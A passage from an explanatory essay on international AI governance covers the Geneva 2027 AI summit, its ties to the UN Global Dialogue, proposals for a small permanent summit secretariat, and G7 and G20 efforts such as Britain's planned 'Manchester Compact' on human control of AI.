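| Participants | A core track and an open track | One broad event |
| Agenda | Three hosts plan together, with a core track on advanced AI | Switzerland chose the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| Frequency | Annual, with a core-group meeting in between | A 16-month gap, with open events beforehand |

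Hosting has followed the plan most closely. The Swiss Federal Council announced its interest two years ahead in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). It then prepared with India and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced the decision there and said Switzerland looked forward to working with the UAE, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. So three successive hosts are at least in contact, and the series has moved from Asia to Europe and will go on to the Gulf. Switzerland is also the kind of neutral venue that Velasco and colleagues wanted, but it is not on their provisional Track 1 list, so under their rules it could not have hosted.

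Continuity is weaker in the other elements. The published plans for Geneva mention no team that would go on to work on the UAE summit. Switzerland's environment and transport ministry leads the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates them as the government's delegate. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda.

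The agenda doesn't guarantee that advanced AI will be discussed either. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Severe risks could fit under the second, and the office says the framework leaves room for new developments. But a country that wants to return to the thresholds ministers planned at Seoul will have to push for it. The "Road to Geneva" events before the summit are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, so they differ from the small technical meeting in the AIGI plan.

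#### Sharing a city with the UN

Geneva also hosted the first UN Dialogue. Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* gave the venue as Palexpo, where the 2027 summit will be held. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. That is seven weeks before the Geneva summit. If the Dialogue keeps alternating between the two cities, it will return to Geneva in 2028, when the summit is in the UAE.

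Holding the two meetings together would have some practical advantages. Delegates could attend both in one trip, and many small countries already have diplomats in Geneva. The UN panel could also present its findings to both audiences at once.

The summit would be harder to keep distinct. A host could hardly hold a closed session of leading AI countries next door to a meeting open to all 193 UN members without angering the countries left out. The United States might also be less willing to come, since its delegation at New Delhi rejected global governance of AI. A separate Swiss summit gives the United States a way to take part without backing a UN process.

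The seven-week gap may therefore be more useful than a shared venue. Governments could work in Geneva on the priorities from New York that need the companies present, such as testing agents. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, has said that Switzerland wants the summit to connect rule-making, science and practical uses more closely, and to involve developing countries. Those aims are compatible with dividing the work this way, though Switzerland hasn't announced such a plan.

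### Is a permanent structure worth having?

Large meetings have a poor record of producing commitments. The New Delhi declaration was not binding, and the Geneva Dialogue ended with only a summary. A secretariat might make summits more regular without making them produce more commitments.

A small core team would follow up on what governments and companies had already promised. The risk thresholds planned at Seoul never appeared, and outside researchers had to count the companies' missing safety frameworks. A core team could have put both on the French agenda, but it could not have made France pursue them. Velasco and colleagues accept that political will matters more than any institutional design. They also warn that too many rules could put off the heads of government whose personal interest made the early summits work. That is a good reason to prefer a team of a few people to a treaty-based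 secretariat.

Supporters of smaller groups can point to the G7. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that its members agreed in June 2026 on measures to protect children, including safety by design and coordinated action against AI-generated abuse material. They also aimed for compatible rules among advanced economies. France, the host, involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions.

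But the G7 does not include China, so it can't settle how the two leading AI powers should handle a dangerous model. Most other countries have no say in any such group. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* cites a World Economic Forum count in which 118 countries belong to no significant international AI governance initiative and seven, all developed, belong to every one. Still, small groups seem better at producing specific commitments. The AIGI plan would keep that advantage and add China, but Track 1 needs a few African and Latin American members for other governments to accept the results.

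Every state has a voice at the UN, but agreement there is slow. The resolution came 11 months after the Global Digital Compact, and the first report took almost another year. By contrast, the interim version of Bengio's report appeared about six months after Bletchley. Yik Chan Chin, a professor in Beijing who spoke alongside Daws in 2024, described negotiations between states as "very slow" from personal experience.

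Earlier in the same discussion, Daws had argued that the UN can move fast when its members want it to, as it did in response to Ebola and food emergencies, and that slowness sometimes helps countries understand each other. The panel's record partly supports this, since the delay came from governments and the experts needed only three months once they could start. Mauricio Gibson, a British official who also spoke in 2024, suggested that the UN save time by building on existing work, such as the report Britain supports, instead of creating new bodies.

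Some researchers want the UN to go much further. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that governments negotiate a single framework agreement with annexes, including a common way to evaluate frontier models. This would fill the gap that the summits left after Seoul. Such an agreement looks out of reach while the United States opposes global governance. For now, the UN is better placed to spread evidence and agree on priorities.

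Britain is trying another route, through the G20. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

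The G20 is small enough for its members to negotiate, and it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. It therefore has much of what Daws liked about Bletchley and a broader membership than the AIGI's Track 1. But it could duplicate the other two processes. In the first half of the year, governments will already be negotiating priorities at the UN and preparing for Geneva, and those with only a handful of AI specialists will struggle to follow all three.
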